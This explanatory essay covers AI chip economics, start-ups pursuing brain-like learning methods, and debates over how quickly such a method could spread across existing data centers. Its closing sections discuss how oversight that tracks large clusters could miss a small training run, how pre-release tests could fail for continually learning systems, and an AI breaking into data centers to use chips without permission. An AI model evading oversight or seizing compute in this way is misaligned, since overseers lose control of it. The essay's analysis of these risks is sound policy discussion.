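The large AI companies bought unusual hardware once it ran transformers in a way that GPUs could not easily match. But the amounts are still small. Cerebras's revenue for all of 2025 was about what Nvidia's data center business took in each day.

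Judging by Groq and Cerebras alone would make the odds of success look far too good. They and Graphcore are among the best known of a much larger group, and most of the others did worse. Wave Computing, which had designed its own AI chip, filed for bankruptcy in 2020. Intel bought Nervana in 2016 and dropped its chips less than four years later. SambaNova, valued at $5 billion in 2021, was reportedly discussing a sale to Intel for about $1.6 billion at the end of 2025.

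A further bias matters more for a brain-like method. All these chips can multiply matrices, so their makers could turn to transformers when their original market proved disappointing. A company whose chip was excellent for some other algorithm but useless for transformers would not have had that option, and few people would have heard of it.

### Chips inspired by the brain

Intel's Loihi comes closer to that description. Its artificial neurons send signals only intermittently, in brief pulses, as real neurons do, so the inactive parts of the chip use little power. The connections can also change on the chip in response to local activity. Intel introduced Loihi in 2017 and a second version in 2021, and has mainly provided them to research partners instead of selling them. The largest system, with 1,152 chips, went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024.

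IBM's NorthPole, announced in 2023, is modeled less closely on the brain. It puts memory next to its computing cores, but it doesn't use pulses and can't learn, so it only runs networks trained on other machines. In 2024 IBM used 16 NorthPole cards to run a language model with three billion parameters, and reported very fast answers at low power. So NorthPole came closer than the other brain-inspired designs to being useful in a data center, and it was also the most like Groq's chip.

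Start-ups in this field have sold very little. BrainChip, an Australian-listed company that makes pulse-based chips for small devices, had revenue of about $0.4 million in 2024. Rain AI had backing from OpenAI's Sam Altman and a tentative order from OpenAI for $51 million of chips, but it failed to raise more money and was looking for a buyer in 2025. Investors were still funding the field in December 2025, when Unconventional AI, whose founder Naveen Rao had also co-founded Nervana, raised $475 million to design computers that work more like the brain.

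Such chips may have sold poorly partly because the usual argument for them, energy efficiency, has weakened. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a human brain uses about 6 joules per spoken word, by dividing its 20 watts of power by a typical rate of speech. In a comparison of 12 language models, Nvidia GPUs used less than that per word. The comparison is rough, since the brain does much else during speech, and a model that reasons at length before answering would use more energy than these figures suggest. But sellers can no longer assume that brain-like hardware would be cheaper to run.

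GPUs reach this efficiency only by handling many users' requests together. Olin-Ammentorp therefore sees better opportunities for brain-inspired hardware outside data centers, for instance in machines that must learn from their surroundings. He recommends working on dense, cheap memory built into the processor and on learning in place, since large companies are already making multiplication more efficient. If he is right about the market, the first successful brain-like chips might not compete with the large data centers.

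Some hardware that companies now buy for transformers could suit a brain-like method better than a GPU does. In the earlier example, a method that changed its weights after every token used only 0.4 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Cerebras advertises that its third chip can do 125 quadrillion operations and read 21 quadrillion bytes a second, or about 12 operations for each 16-bit number it reads. A method that did one multiplication and one addition per number could use about 17 percent of the chip's capacity, roughly 40 times the share in the example. The model would still have to fit in the chip's memory, and software written for transformers would need replacing.

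Cerebras started with a chip for AI in general, but its success has tied it to the transformer. It tells investors that its software is currently optimized for large language models and models that handle images, and warns that it could lose customers while adapting to a very different model design.

### Chips for one method or one model

Etched, a Californian start-up, deliberately designed its chip, Sohu, to run only transformers. Leaving out the circuits that make a GPU flexible frees more of the chip for the arithmetic that transformers need. Etched's chief executive, Gavin Uberti, admitted in 2024 that the company would fail if transformers fell out of use. It raised $120 million that year and reportedly about $500 million more in January 2026.

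Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, goes further and builds a single model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip never has to fetch them. In February 2026 Taalas showed a chip that contained a small Llama model with eight billion parameters and said it produced about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. The company had raised over $200 million by then. To change the model, Taalas has to manufacture new chips, though it says it needs to alter only two layers of the design and can do this in about two months.

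A change in learning method would make both kinds of chip useless for new work. Owners could keep running the old model on them as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity, but could not switch them to scientific computing as they could with GPUs.

Such narrow chips would still do little to delay a new method if their owners expected to replace them soon. Suppose one company spends $1 billion a year on chips that hold a single model and replaces them every year. Another spends the same amount on general accelerators that it depreciates over six years. Just after a purchase, the first company has $1 billion of chips on its books and the second has $3.5 billion. The first company's chips are much harder to reuse, but it has less to lose and will choose new chips within a year.

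Etched's chip can run new transformers as they come out, so it could stay in service for many years. Its owners would be making a long-lived investment, as GPU buyers do, but could not switch the machines to other work. If large companies bought many such chips, they would have a much stronger reason to hope that transformers stayed in use.

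## Start-ups funded to replace today's language models

Some start-ups want to change how AI models learn instead of which chips they run on. In 2026, investors put about $3.8 billion into four of these companies, most of which had no product to sell. This funding is at odds with the claim by critics of the scaling paradigm that investors' commitment to scaling deprives such alternatives of money.

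### The companies and their methods

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for more than a decade, left in 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs in Paris. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that its first funding round raised $1.03 billion. AMI trains mainly on video and other sensor data, aiming to build a model that predicts what will happen next in its surroundings and what an action would change. Sacra reports that AMI builds on a family of designs called JEPA, in which a network is given part of a scene and predicts an abstract summary of the rest rather than every pixel.

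The best evidence for JEPA comes from LeCun's time at Meta. In 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, which had learned from over a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed new objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. But V-JEPA 2 is still a transformer trained by backpropagation, so it differs from today's language models more in what it predicts than in how it learns.

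Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up, relies entirely on reinforcement learning. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes a system that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*).

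The case for Ineffable rests largely on AlphaZero, Silver's later program, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, it won 155 games and lost six. But unlike these games, most useful work has no clear score and no simulator that can run it millions of times. AlphaZero also used 5,000 TPUs to generate its practice games, so the method may need a great deal of compute.

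Flapping Airplanes, in San Francisco, wants to build models that learn from far less data. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times as data-efficient as current models, according to The Decoder. This is an estimate of the possible improvement, not a result the company has achieved. It may replace gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The company raised $180 million in January and $1 billion in October, and has no product yet, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026).

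Flourish, run by Thomas Reardon, a co-creator of Internet Explorer, is working on brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. It reportedly raised $500 million with backing from Jeff Bezos (Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*).

Liquid AI, which grew out of research at MIT, took its name from small networks modelled partly on a worm's nervous system. In December 2024 it raised $250 million in a round led by the chipmaker AMD. Its LFM2 models, released in 2025, look much more conventional than those networks. Most of their layers mix each token with a few neighbors, and the rest use attention, as transformers do. A version with 2.6 billion parameters scored 82.4 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, and the company says LFM2 models run up to twice as fast on CPUs as other models of similar size.

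Jeff Hawkins started Numenta, a much older company, in 2005 to work out the brain's algorithms and apply them to AI. Numenta's Subutai Ahmad explains its theory in the Microsoft podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (Burger, Ahmad and Fusi). The outer part of the brain contains roughly 100,000 similar units called cortical columns, each with about 50,000 neurons. Each column builds and keeps updating its own model of the world from the small part it senses, and the columns vote on what they are perceiving.

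In 2021, Numenta reported that networks in which most weights and signals were zero ran up to 100 times as fast as ordinary ones on programmable chips. Two years later, after almost two decades of studying the brain, the company began selling its main commercial product, software for running transformers, the established method, more cheaply on Intel CPUs.

| Company | Funding | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
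| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | Probably GPUs, as in LeCun's work at Meta |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Nvidia GPUs rented from Google Cloud |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million, January 2026, and $1 billion, October 2026 | Nvidia GPUs, with its own low-level software |
| Flourish | About $500 million, reported June 2026 | Unknown |
| Liquid AI | $250 million, December 2024 | GPUs for training, ordinary CPUs and phones for use |
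| Numenta | No known round of similar size | CPUs and programmable chips |

Research from outside these companies bears more directly on brain-like learning. In 2024, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained a network on 2,000 image tasks in a row. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 percent early on to 77 percent by the end, because the network gradually lost its ability to learn. Modifying backpropagation to keep resetting a few little-used neurons prevented the decline. The tasks were far smaller than a language model's, but the method runs on ordinary hardware and anyone can try it. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

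### Why the funding ratio is a weak measure

The funding in the table adds up to about $4.1 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on capital equipment in about two days.

This comparison is weak evidence on whether alternatives are underfunded, because the large companies are mostly buying machines to serve customers, and a method that doesn't work yet has no customers. A first test can also be very cheap. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their largest model on eight GPUs in three and a half days. Even at $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for much faster chips, that run would have cost about $1,300. Their salaries and failed experiments must have cost much more, but still far less than a data center.

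Ben Spector, one of Flapping Airplanes' founders, argues that radical ideas are cheaper to test than small improvements. A small improvement may help a small model but not a large one, so researchers have to test it on large models, which is expensive. A radical idea usually fails on the first small run. He is probably right about the ideas that fail, but an idea that passes the first test still needs larger ones, and some methods may look bad until they are tried in large models.

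By these standards, the start-ups have plenty of money for research. Ineffable's $1.1 billion would pay for almost 200 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, but not for serving a successful product worldwide. All the funding in the table would buy less than a sixth of a gigawatt of data center at the $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt that S&P Global cites.

The spending on data centers may even attract money to some alternatives. Asher Spector, another of Flapping Airplanes' founders, told Bloomberg that getting 10 percent more performance out of each chip would be extremely valuable, as Stanciuc reports. If the four large companies got 10 percent more from half of what they are spending in 2026, the gain would equal about $36 billion of equipment. Companies that profit from scaling are also funding some of the attempts to replace it. Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs and Flapping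 Airplanes, and Alphabet's venture capital arm has invested in Flapping Airplanes.

However, that incentive applies mainly to methods that run on existing chips. At least three of the four companies that raised money in 2026 appear to use GPUs. Their methods should therefore be easy to adopt, but the new money does little to support the search for methods that GPUs run badly. The hardware lottery could persist even with generous funding for new algorithms.

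Funding also depends on the founders' reputations. LeCun and Silver were famous before they started their companies, and an unknown researcher with the same ideas would probably not have raised a billion dollars. Flapping Airplanes is a partial exception, since two of its founders were 25 and 26 when Sequoia invested.

### Sutskever's argument about risk

In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever called the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk use of money. They could expect a better model if they added compute and data to a known recipe, while researchers looking for a new recipe might find nothing. In his view, this led everyone to work on the same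 thing.

Suppose a company can spend $1 billion either on a bigger training run that will almost certainly be worth $1.5 billion, or on 20 research projects at $50 million each, each with a 5 percent chance of producing something worth $2 billion. Together the projects are worth $2 billion on average, but there is a 36 percent chance that all of them fail. A manager who has to defend the result next year may well choose the training run.

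The preference for bigger training runs over experiments doesn't require sunk capital, since a company that rented all its computers would face the same choice. Owning the computers lowers the avoidable cost of both. The expectations of lenders and shareholders may matter more, because a company can show them a schedule for a training run but not for a discovery.

The investor David Cahn argues in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that putting compute first favors projects that produce results in one or two years over those that take five to ten. He also worries that scaling draws talented people away from PhD programs, which could delay the discoveries AI needs.

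Sutskever and Cahn both stand to gain from this view. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised about $3 billion for research, and Cahn's firm, Sequoia, owns part of Flapping Airplanes. The money Sutskever raised and Sequoia invested is also evidence against the idea that investors will pay only for scaling. That idea may have been more accurate before 2025, when start-ups with unusual methods seldom raised such large sums.

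Cahn's worry about people is harder to answer with funding totals. Some experienced researchers are now moving toward alternatives. Kahn reports that four of the six "cofounders" who joined Ineffable in 2026 had worked with Silver at Google DeepMind. But financial accounts don't record students who chose to tune transformers in 2022 instead of studying local learning rules.

### Research inside the large laboratories

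Large companies have also worked on alternatives. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, published the forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer with its own objective and sends no error signal back through the network. Its error rate on a standard test of handwritten digits was about 1.4 percent, similar to that of backpropagation, but it needed about three times as many passes through the data. More recently, Google researchers developed Titans, a design with a memory that changes its own weights as the model reads, and Hope, which updates different parts of a model at different speeds, an idea partly inspired by the brain.

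Microsoft has followed Numenta's work for years. Doug Burger, who leads Microsoft Research, says he has visited Ahmad and discussed collaborations with him. Microsoft spends heavily on transformers, but in the same podcast Burger's colleague Nicolò Fusi, a senior researcher, argues that older recurrent networks, which process a text in sequence, could have learned from the same data. He thinks transformers did so well partly because they removed a computational bottleneck and came at the right time.

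Meta paid for LeCun's work on JEPA for years, but in 2025 it reorganized its AI research around a new group seeking superintelligence and cut about 600 jobs, some of them in the laboratory he had founded. He left soon afterward. Investors then put more than a billion dollars into his start-up, so the research continued outside Meta.

Large laboratories also use much of their compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute the year before. About $5 billion of this went to research and training, but only a minority of that paid for the final training runs of released models. Most of the experiments presumably concerned transformers, and the estimate doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on alternatives. But 1 percent of the $5 billion would have paid for about nine training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Such a laboratory could seriously test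 a new method without buying more chips, if its managers thought the method worth a small share of the budget.

Sutskever said his company trails larger rivals by less in research compute than in total spending, because those rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects.

### What a successful start-up would do

Flapping Airplanes plans to eventually sell its technology for making AI cheaper to other companies. Licensing would spare it the cost of building data centers, but a learning method is hard to license. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot judge an idea until they know it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Patents helped the owners of the oxygen steelmaking furnace license it, and their customers could also inspect a working plant. In AI, rivals matched OpenAI's reasoning models within months, even though OpenAI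 had kept its algorithm secret.

Liquid AI avoids some of this problem by licensing finished models, which customers can test without learning how the company trained them. This works well for small models that run on the customer's own devices, and AMI Labs could perhaps do the same with robot manufacturers.

Ineffable already rents its machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs on Google Cloud. If its method worked, the easiest way for it to grow would be to rent more machines. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew this way. Microsoft supplied money and computing capacity to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google supplied both to Anthropic. A cloud company has a reason to help such a tenant even if the tenant's models compete with its own, because it earns rent and may own shares in the tenant.

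A start-up could also sell itself, as AlexNet's creators did to Google. Nvidia's deal with Groq had much the same effect. Buying the team as well as the idea reduces Arrow's problem, because the people who discovered a method know a lot about it that they have not written down. At Flapping Airplanes' October valuation of $6 billion, the price would be no great obstacle, since Alphabet spends that much on capital equipment in about 11 days. But investors who accepted that valuation before there was a product would want far more after a breakthrough, and regulators might object to an outright purchase.

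Past cases suggest that a start-up with a general method would rent capacity from a large company, often in exchange for shares, or sell itself to one. It would rarely raise enough money to build its own data centers first. Nucor built its own steel mills, but these were minimills, which needed relatively little capital. An AI start-up could more easily build its own data centers if its method needed very little compute.

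## How incumbents would meet a superior brain-like method

None of the start-ups has yet produced a method that rivals language models. If a start-up or a university did, how the companies that own the data centers responded would depend on what hardware the method ran on and how soon they noticed it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the method would need so little computing power that large data centers would hardly matter to its invention. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the large laboratories could very quickly devote their existing clusters to it.

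### Byrnes's argument

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the human brain is proof that a much better learning algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's outer part, is largely one circuit repeated many times, and the genome that specifies the whole brain is small. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found and that language models lack.

He guesses that a human-level system could run on one gaming GPU and could even be trained on one, though he expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100s. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what language models needed in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² operations. At the speed Meta reported for a Llama 4 model, ten H100s would finish that in about two months, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $28,000.

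The estimate for running such a system comes from Byrnes's earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on roughly 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If each signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain does at most 100 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card does about 83 trillion. Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that a gaming PC with this card would be enough, once researchers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

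If he is right, tens of thousands of people and organizations could train such a system once the method was known. He also thinks that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at essentially all intellectual work, would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. The transition might take two years or happen within a single training run.

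Byrnes's reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which quickly makes them useful. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. He thinks the hard part is getting this to work at all, and that a system able to reach human level could keep improving.

### Objections to Byrnes

Memory is the weakest part of the hardware estimate. Byrnes first thought the brain stored at most 10 gigabytes, then raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people who have memorized thousands of books. The higher limit is more than an RTX 4090 can hold. One commenter on the 2025 post counted a byte for every synapse, which comes to 100 terabytes, or about 3,000 times the memory of the best gaming card. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and computing, thinks training would take around 1,000 GPUs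 because of the memory it needs, not the arithmetic.

However, renting 1,000 GPUs for two weeks at $2 an hour each would cost about $670,000, which many universities and companies could afford. So even if Byrnes is wrong about the gaming card, he could still be right that the large companies could not keep the method to themselves.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects mainly to the suddenness. In the replies to *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that researchers will first have a weaker, less efficient version, and will probably combine it with language models. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will have automated much of AI research on a far bigger cluster. A simple core also doesn't guarantee quick progress. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet they took many years to develop.

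He also reads the history of game-playing programs differently. From AlphaZero's results, he estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much computing. If the first training run cost $28,000, that increase would bring the cost to roughly $1 million to $9 million, which would hardly slow anyone down. But he expects each tenfold increase in computing to bring a much smaller improvement in practice, at least around the level of top humans. If that smaller improvement held over the whole range, reaching a strongly superhuman level would take about 40,000 times as much computing and cost over $1 billion. Only well-funded companies could then afford it, even if a student had discovered the method.

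Another commenter points out that evolution works by small improvements, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers might find a few of them, build something impressive, and then need years to find the others. A third replies that people copying a finished design, unlike evolution, may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, as when someone copies a modern steam engine piece by piece.

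Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built a powerful AI. That scenario is only the most extreme version of what Byrnes expects. Greenblatt seems more likely to be right about the order of events, because anyone with a promising but inefficient method and access to a large cluster would run the method on the cluster. Byrnes's best answer is that people run far more experiments on small machines than on large ones, so the discovery could easily happen on a small one.

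### Alexander's argument

Alexander (2026) writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that new methods have been useful in the past because they let companies keep scaling after more computing stopped improving an old method's results. Language models still improve with scale, so he thinks the leading laboratories won't risk anything radically different. If scaling stopped working, he predicts "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories tried proposals they already had, until one worked and progress resumed from where it had stopped.

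ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the machines, so any laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

He estimates how soon such a method might appear with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted already. In one common version, if the last advance of a certain size came *a* years ago, the chance that the next is still missing after *t* more years is

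a / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50 percent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25 percent chance of an advance of that size within about five years. But if a brain-like method is as big a step as neural networks themselves, which date from the 1950s, the chance won't reach 25 percent for more than 20 years. The formula doesn't show which of these advances a brain-like method would resemble.

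Several replies to Byrnes are also relevant to Alexander's argument. One commenter sees no good reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years if language models fall short, because neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's algorithm without finding it. Another answers that researchers could not afford the necessary experiments until recently. The second commenter estimates that a training run using as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030.

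Greenblatt's point about mixtures counts against Alexander's prediction that laboratories will wait. If part of a brain-like method improved a language model, laboratories could adopt that part while scaling still worked. A rival's success could also force them to act, as o1-preview did in 2024. Alexander's figure of a few months covers only choosing among proposals and trying them. If none of the proposals was complete, the delay would also include the time to finish the research, which took years for mixture-of-experts.

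### What an incumbent would do in each case

**If the method ran well on present accelerators,** the company's machines would become more valuable, because each could do more or better work. Its trained transformers would lose value, as would much of its engineers' knowledge of them. The company could switch its research machines first, without interrupting service to customers, and move the rest as the new models became good enough to sell. Alexander's prediction of a quick change is most convincing in this case.

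**The method runs poorly on them.** At first the company would gain little and lose nothing. It would keep selling transformers while a team rewrote the method's software, and it might order some chips with faster memory. Byrnes thinks GPUs would not be ideal for a brain-like method but would "work well enough" once researchers adapted the software. He expects them to do this while the method is still a curiosity, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that could take weeks. If he is right, this case would soon become the previous one.

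Cannell is more doubtful about GPUs. According to his figures, quoted in Byrnes's 2023 post, a GPU of that time could do about 1,000 low-precision operations for every byte it fetched from memory, while a brain-like chip would do about one. An owner might still run a brain-like method on GPUs, leaving much of their arithmetic capacity idle, if the results were valuable enough.

**If the method needs new chips,** the company would keep its land, buildings and power, and could expand more cheaply than before. It would lose much of the income it had expected from its old chips. It would also have to wait for the new ones, so a company with cash might try to reserve factory capacity or buy the start-up that designed them.

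How fast the old clusters would be replaced depends on the replacement rule. Suppose a unit of AI output costs $10 in total on the present machines, of which $2 is avoidable. That share, a fifth, is plausible. If a gigawatt of data center costs $27.5 billion and Alphabet's spending split and useful lives apply, with buildings lasting 25 years, the equipment and buildings cost about $3.4 billion a year. Electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.6 billion, or 15 percent of the total before staff and repairs. The last column of the table assumes that competition pushes the price of a unit down to its full cost on the new chips.

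| Full cost on new chips | New orders go to | Working clusters | Old clusters' earnings above avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.50 | New chips | Keep running | $7.50 |
| $5 | New chips | Keep running | $3 |
| $2.50 | New chips | Keep running | $0.50 |
| $1.50 | New chips | Retire | None |

If a new method were 5 percent cheaper, a company would choose it for every hardware order it had not already signed. It would retire its working clusters only if the method were more than five times cheaper. Between those thresholds, the company could run both kinds of machine for years, and outsiders might think it was sticking with transformers even though it was buying only the new chips.

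**If the method needs very little compute**, an incumbent could adopt it at once, but so could everyone else. The incumbent would no longer be short of capacity, and it would no longer need many of its unfinished buildings. It would cancel what orders it could. The method would make the business as easy to enter as minimills made steelmaking, so the incumbent would rely on its customers and data to hold off newcomers.

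Byrnes's scenario is only partly like this. Training would be cheap, but each copy would still occupy about one GPU while it worked, so running 100 million copies at once would take about 100 million GPUs. The large companies would lose their advantage in developing AI but keep a very valuable advantage in running it.

### When the new method can do what language models cannot

The replacement rule no longer applies once the new method can do work that no language model can do at any price, because that work has no old cost to compare with the new one.

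For example, an accelerator might earn $4 an hour running a transformer and cost $1 an hour to keep switched on. A brain-like system that could do an experienced engineer's job without supervision might earn $40 an hour. If it ran on the same accelerator, the owner would switch for the extra $36, even if it didn't make ordinary chatbot answers cheaper. If it needed a new machine that cost $15 an hour to buy and run, the owner should still buy one, even though that is 15 times the old machine's avoidable cost.

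The owner might even scrap working accelerators that still earned a profit, because grid connections are scarce. An old machine that earns $3 an hour above its avoidable cost might be using power that a new machine could use to earn $25 an hour above its full cost. Keeping the old machine would then mean giving up that $25. Owners with spare power would not have this reason to scrap old machines, and could sell both kinds of service.

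Competition would make it dangerous for incumbents to wait. A company that cuts costs more slowly than its competitors earns less, but it may lose its customers if it cannot offer an important service at all. Past spending would then have very little influence on the decision to switch, because the gain would be much larger than anything the old machines could earn.

### Noticing the method

This assumes that the company knows the method is better. A brain-like system that learned from scratch would do badly at almost everything at first, and would compete for attention with language models that already write software and prove theorems. Byrnes expects the next method to attract little interest or money until it can do something that language models can't. He thinks that shortly before its breakthrough it might look like probabilistic programming does today, a minor field with some enthusiasts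 and a few commercial uses.

A laboratory could easily reject a superior brain-like method if it compared scores instead of rates of improvement. In a hypothetical case, a language model's error rate halves with every hundredfold increase in computing, while the new method's halves with every tenfold increase.

| Computing, relative to the first test | Language model's error rate | New method's error rate |
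|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25% | 0.6% |

The new method has lost the first two tests, but by less in the second. A researcher extrapolating from these results would expect it to match the existing method at 10,000 times the computing used in the first test. If the first test cost $1,000, that one would cost $10 million. A large laboratory could afford many such tests, so its clusters would be very useful for finding out whether the new method was better.

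The managers would still have reason to hesitate, since many methods improve quickly at first and then stop. Laboratories also mostly measure what a model can do when they test it, so they might miss the main strength of a brain-like system, which might be what it could learn in the following week. And if Byrnes is right that nothing impressive happens until nearly every part is in place, the managers would see no early trend.

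Incumbents' sunk investment in specialists and software makes them less receptive to an unfamiliar method, but their investment in computing could let them find out in a few weeks whether it is better. They could therefore take years to notice a better method but only months to start using it, at least if it ran on existing chips.

An outside team might also keep quiet about its method. Byrnes argues that the developers of such a cheap method would face little pressure to earn revenue and would rather improve the system than prepare it for customers. The large companies might then not hear of the system until it was already very capable.

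### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes argued in 2025 that a much better method could exist even though nobody had found it, which some people doubt. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it, despite a $1 million prize and the prospect of lasting fame. He thought that even billions of dollars of effort might not have been enough, and that the proof might still turn out to be simple.

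On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks of all of its roughly 17 million lines finished without errors.

The proof supports Byrnes's point that a problem can resist effort for a very long time and still have a solution. It also shows how badly people can judge how close a solution is. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though it had improved a related result. In August, three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no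 closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

But Byrnes also predicted that language models would help researchers find the next method only in the way that software libraries and search engines do. This now looks much less likely. In number theory, Alpöge supplied an important idea and guided Claude to the right setting, and he says Claude then far outpaced him. A model that can do this might well contribute original ideas about learning algorithms.

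If so, the next method is more likely to come from a large laboratory or from someone who uses its models. The laboratories can use their strongest models before anyone else and have the computing power to test many ideas at once, so their investment in transformers would help produce the method that replaces transformers.

The proof is only moderate evidence of this, because everybody knew exactly what had to be proved and a computer could check every step. Researchers have not agreed on what a brain-like learning method must do, and a promising idea may fail its first experiments because of a poorly chosen setting or too little training. Language models could run and even choose those experiments, but somebody would still have to decide which failed ideas to try again.

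The first proof was also far longer than necessary. Five days after the announcement there was a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which Rubinstein also checked. The computing that a learning method needs might fall in a similar way, though the comparison is loose because shortening a proof is a different task. Greenblatt could then be right that the first version will need a huge cluster, and Byrnes that a far smaller machine will soon be enough.

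### Millions of copies on existing chips

Data centers built for transformers could make the arrival of a brain-like system much more sudden. If the system ran on existing accelerators, its owner could use it on a very large scale without building anything first. Researchers call this a compute overhang, a stock of chips that a new algorithm can use as soon as somebody finds it.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much memory each one needs. The table shows how many would fit on a million of Nvidia's B200 chips, which have 192 gigabytes each. The calculation leaves out working memory and assumes the chips are fast enough.

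| Memory for each copy | Basis | Copies on a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | Byrnes's first limit | 19 million |
| 100 gigabytes | Byrnes's revised limit, one copy per chip | 1 million |
| 100 terabytes | One byte per synapse | About 1,900 |

Even the smallest number of copies would be comparable to a large research institute working around the clock, and the larger numbers to the workforce of a country. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies by the time the method arrives. Sending 100 gigabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes eight seconds, so a company could fill a data center with copies about as fast as it could free the machines from other work.

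Some people have argued that it would be safer to invent human-level AI early, before the stock of chips grows. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was already too late for that to help much. If he was wrong about how little computing power each copy of such an AI needs, the spending since then has made the problem much worse.

A method that needed new chips would spread much more slowly, because factories would have to make them first. That would give governments and customers time to see what the early systems did. If the method ran on existing chips, the owners of those chips would gain the most and everyone else would have the least warning.

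Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on tracking large clusters, since training a leading language model requires one. Such tracking would miss a system trained on ten H100s. Byrnes thinks it would help governments only marginally to know where the giant data centers are and what they are running. One commenter on his post suggests that limits on the size of training runs might even encourage the search for a brain-like method, because laboratories that could not scale up would have to look for better algorithms.

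Tracking would be more useful if Greenblatt is right that the first powerful versions will need a big cluster. Inspectors might then have a year or more of warning, if they looked for unfamiliar methods as well as very large training runs. But tests before release would be less reliable than for today's models. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning may fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

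Large clusters would still matter even if a small team trained the system, because running millions of copies would take millions of chips. A cloud company that knew what its customers were running could refuse to host the copies. Such a refusal would not stop a system that could break into data centers and use the chips without permission, a danger Byrnes describes.
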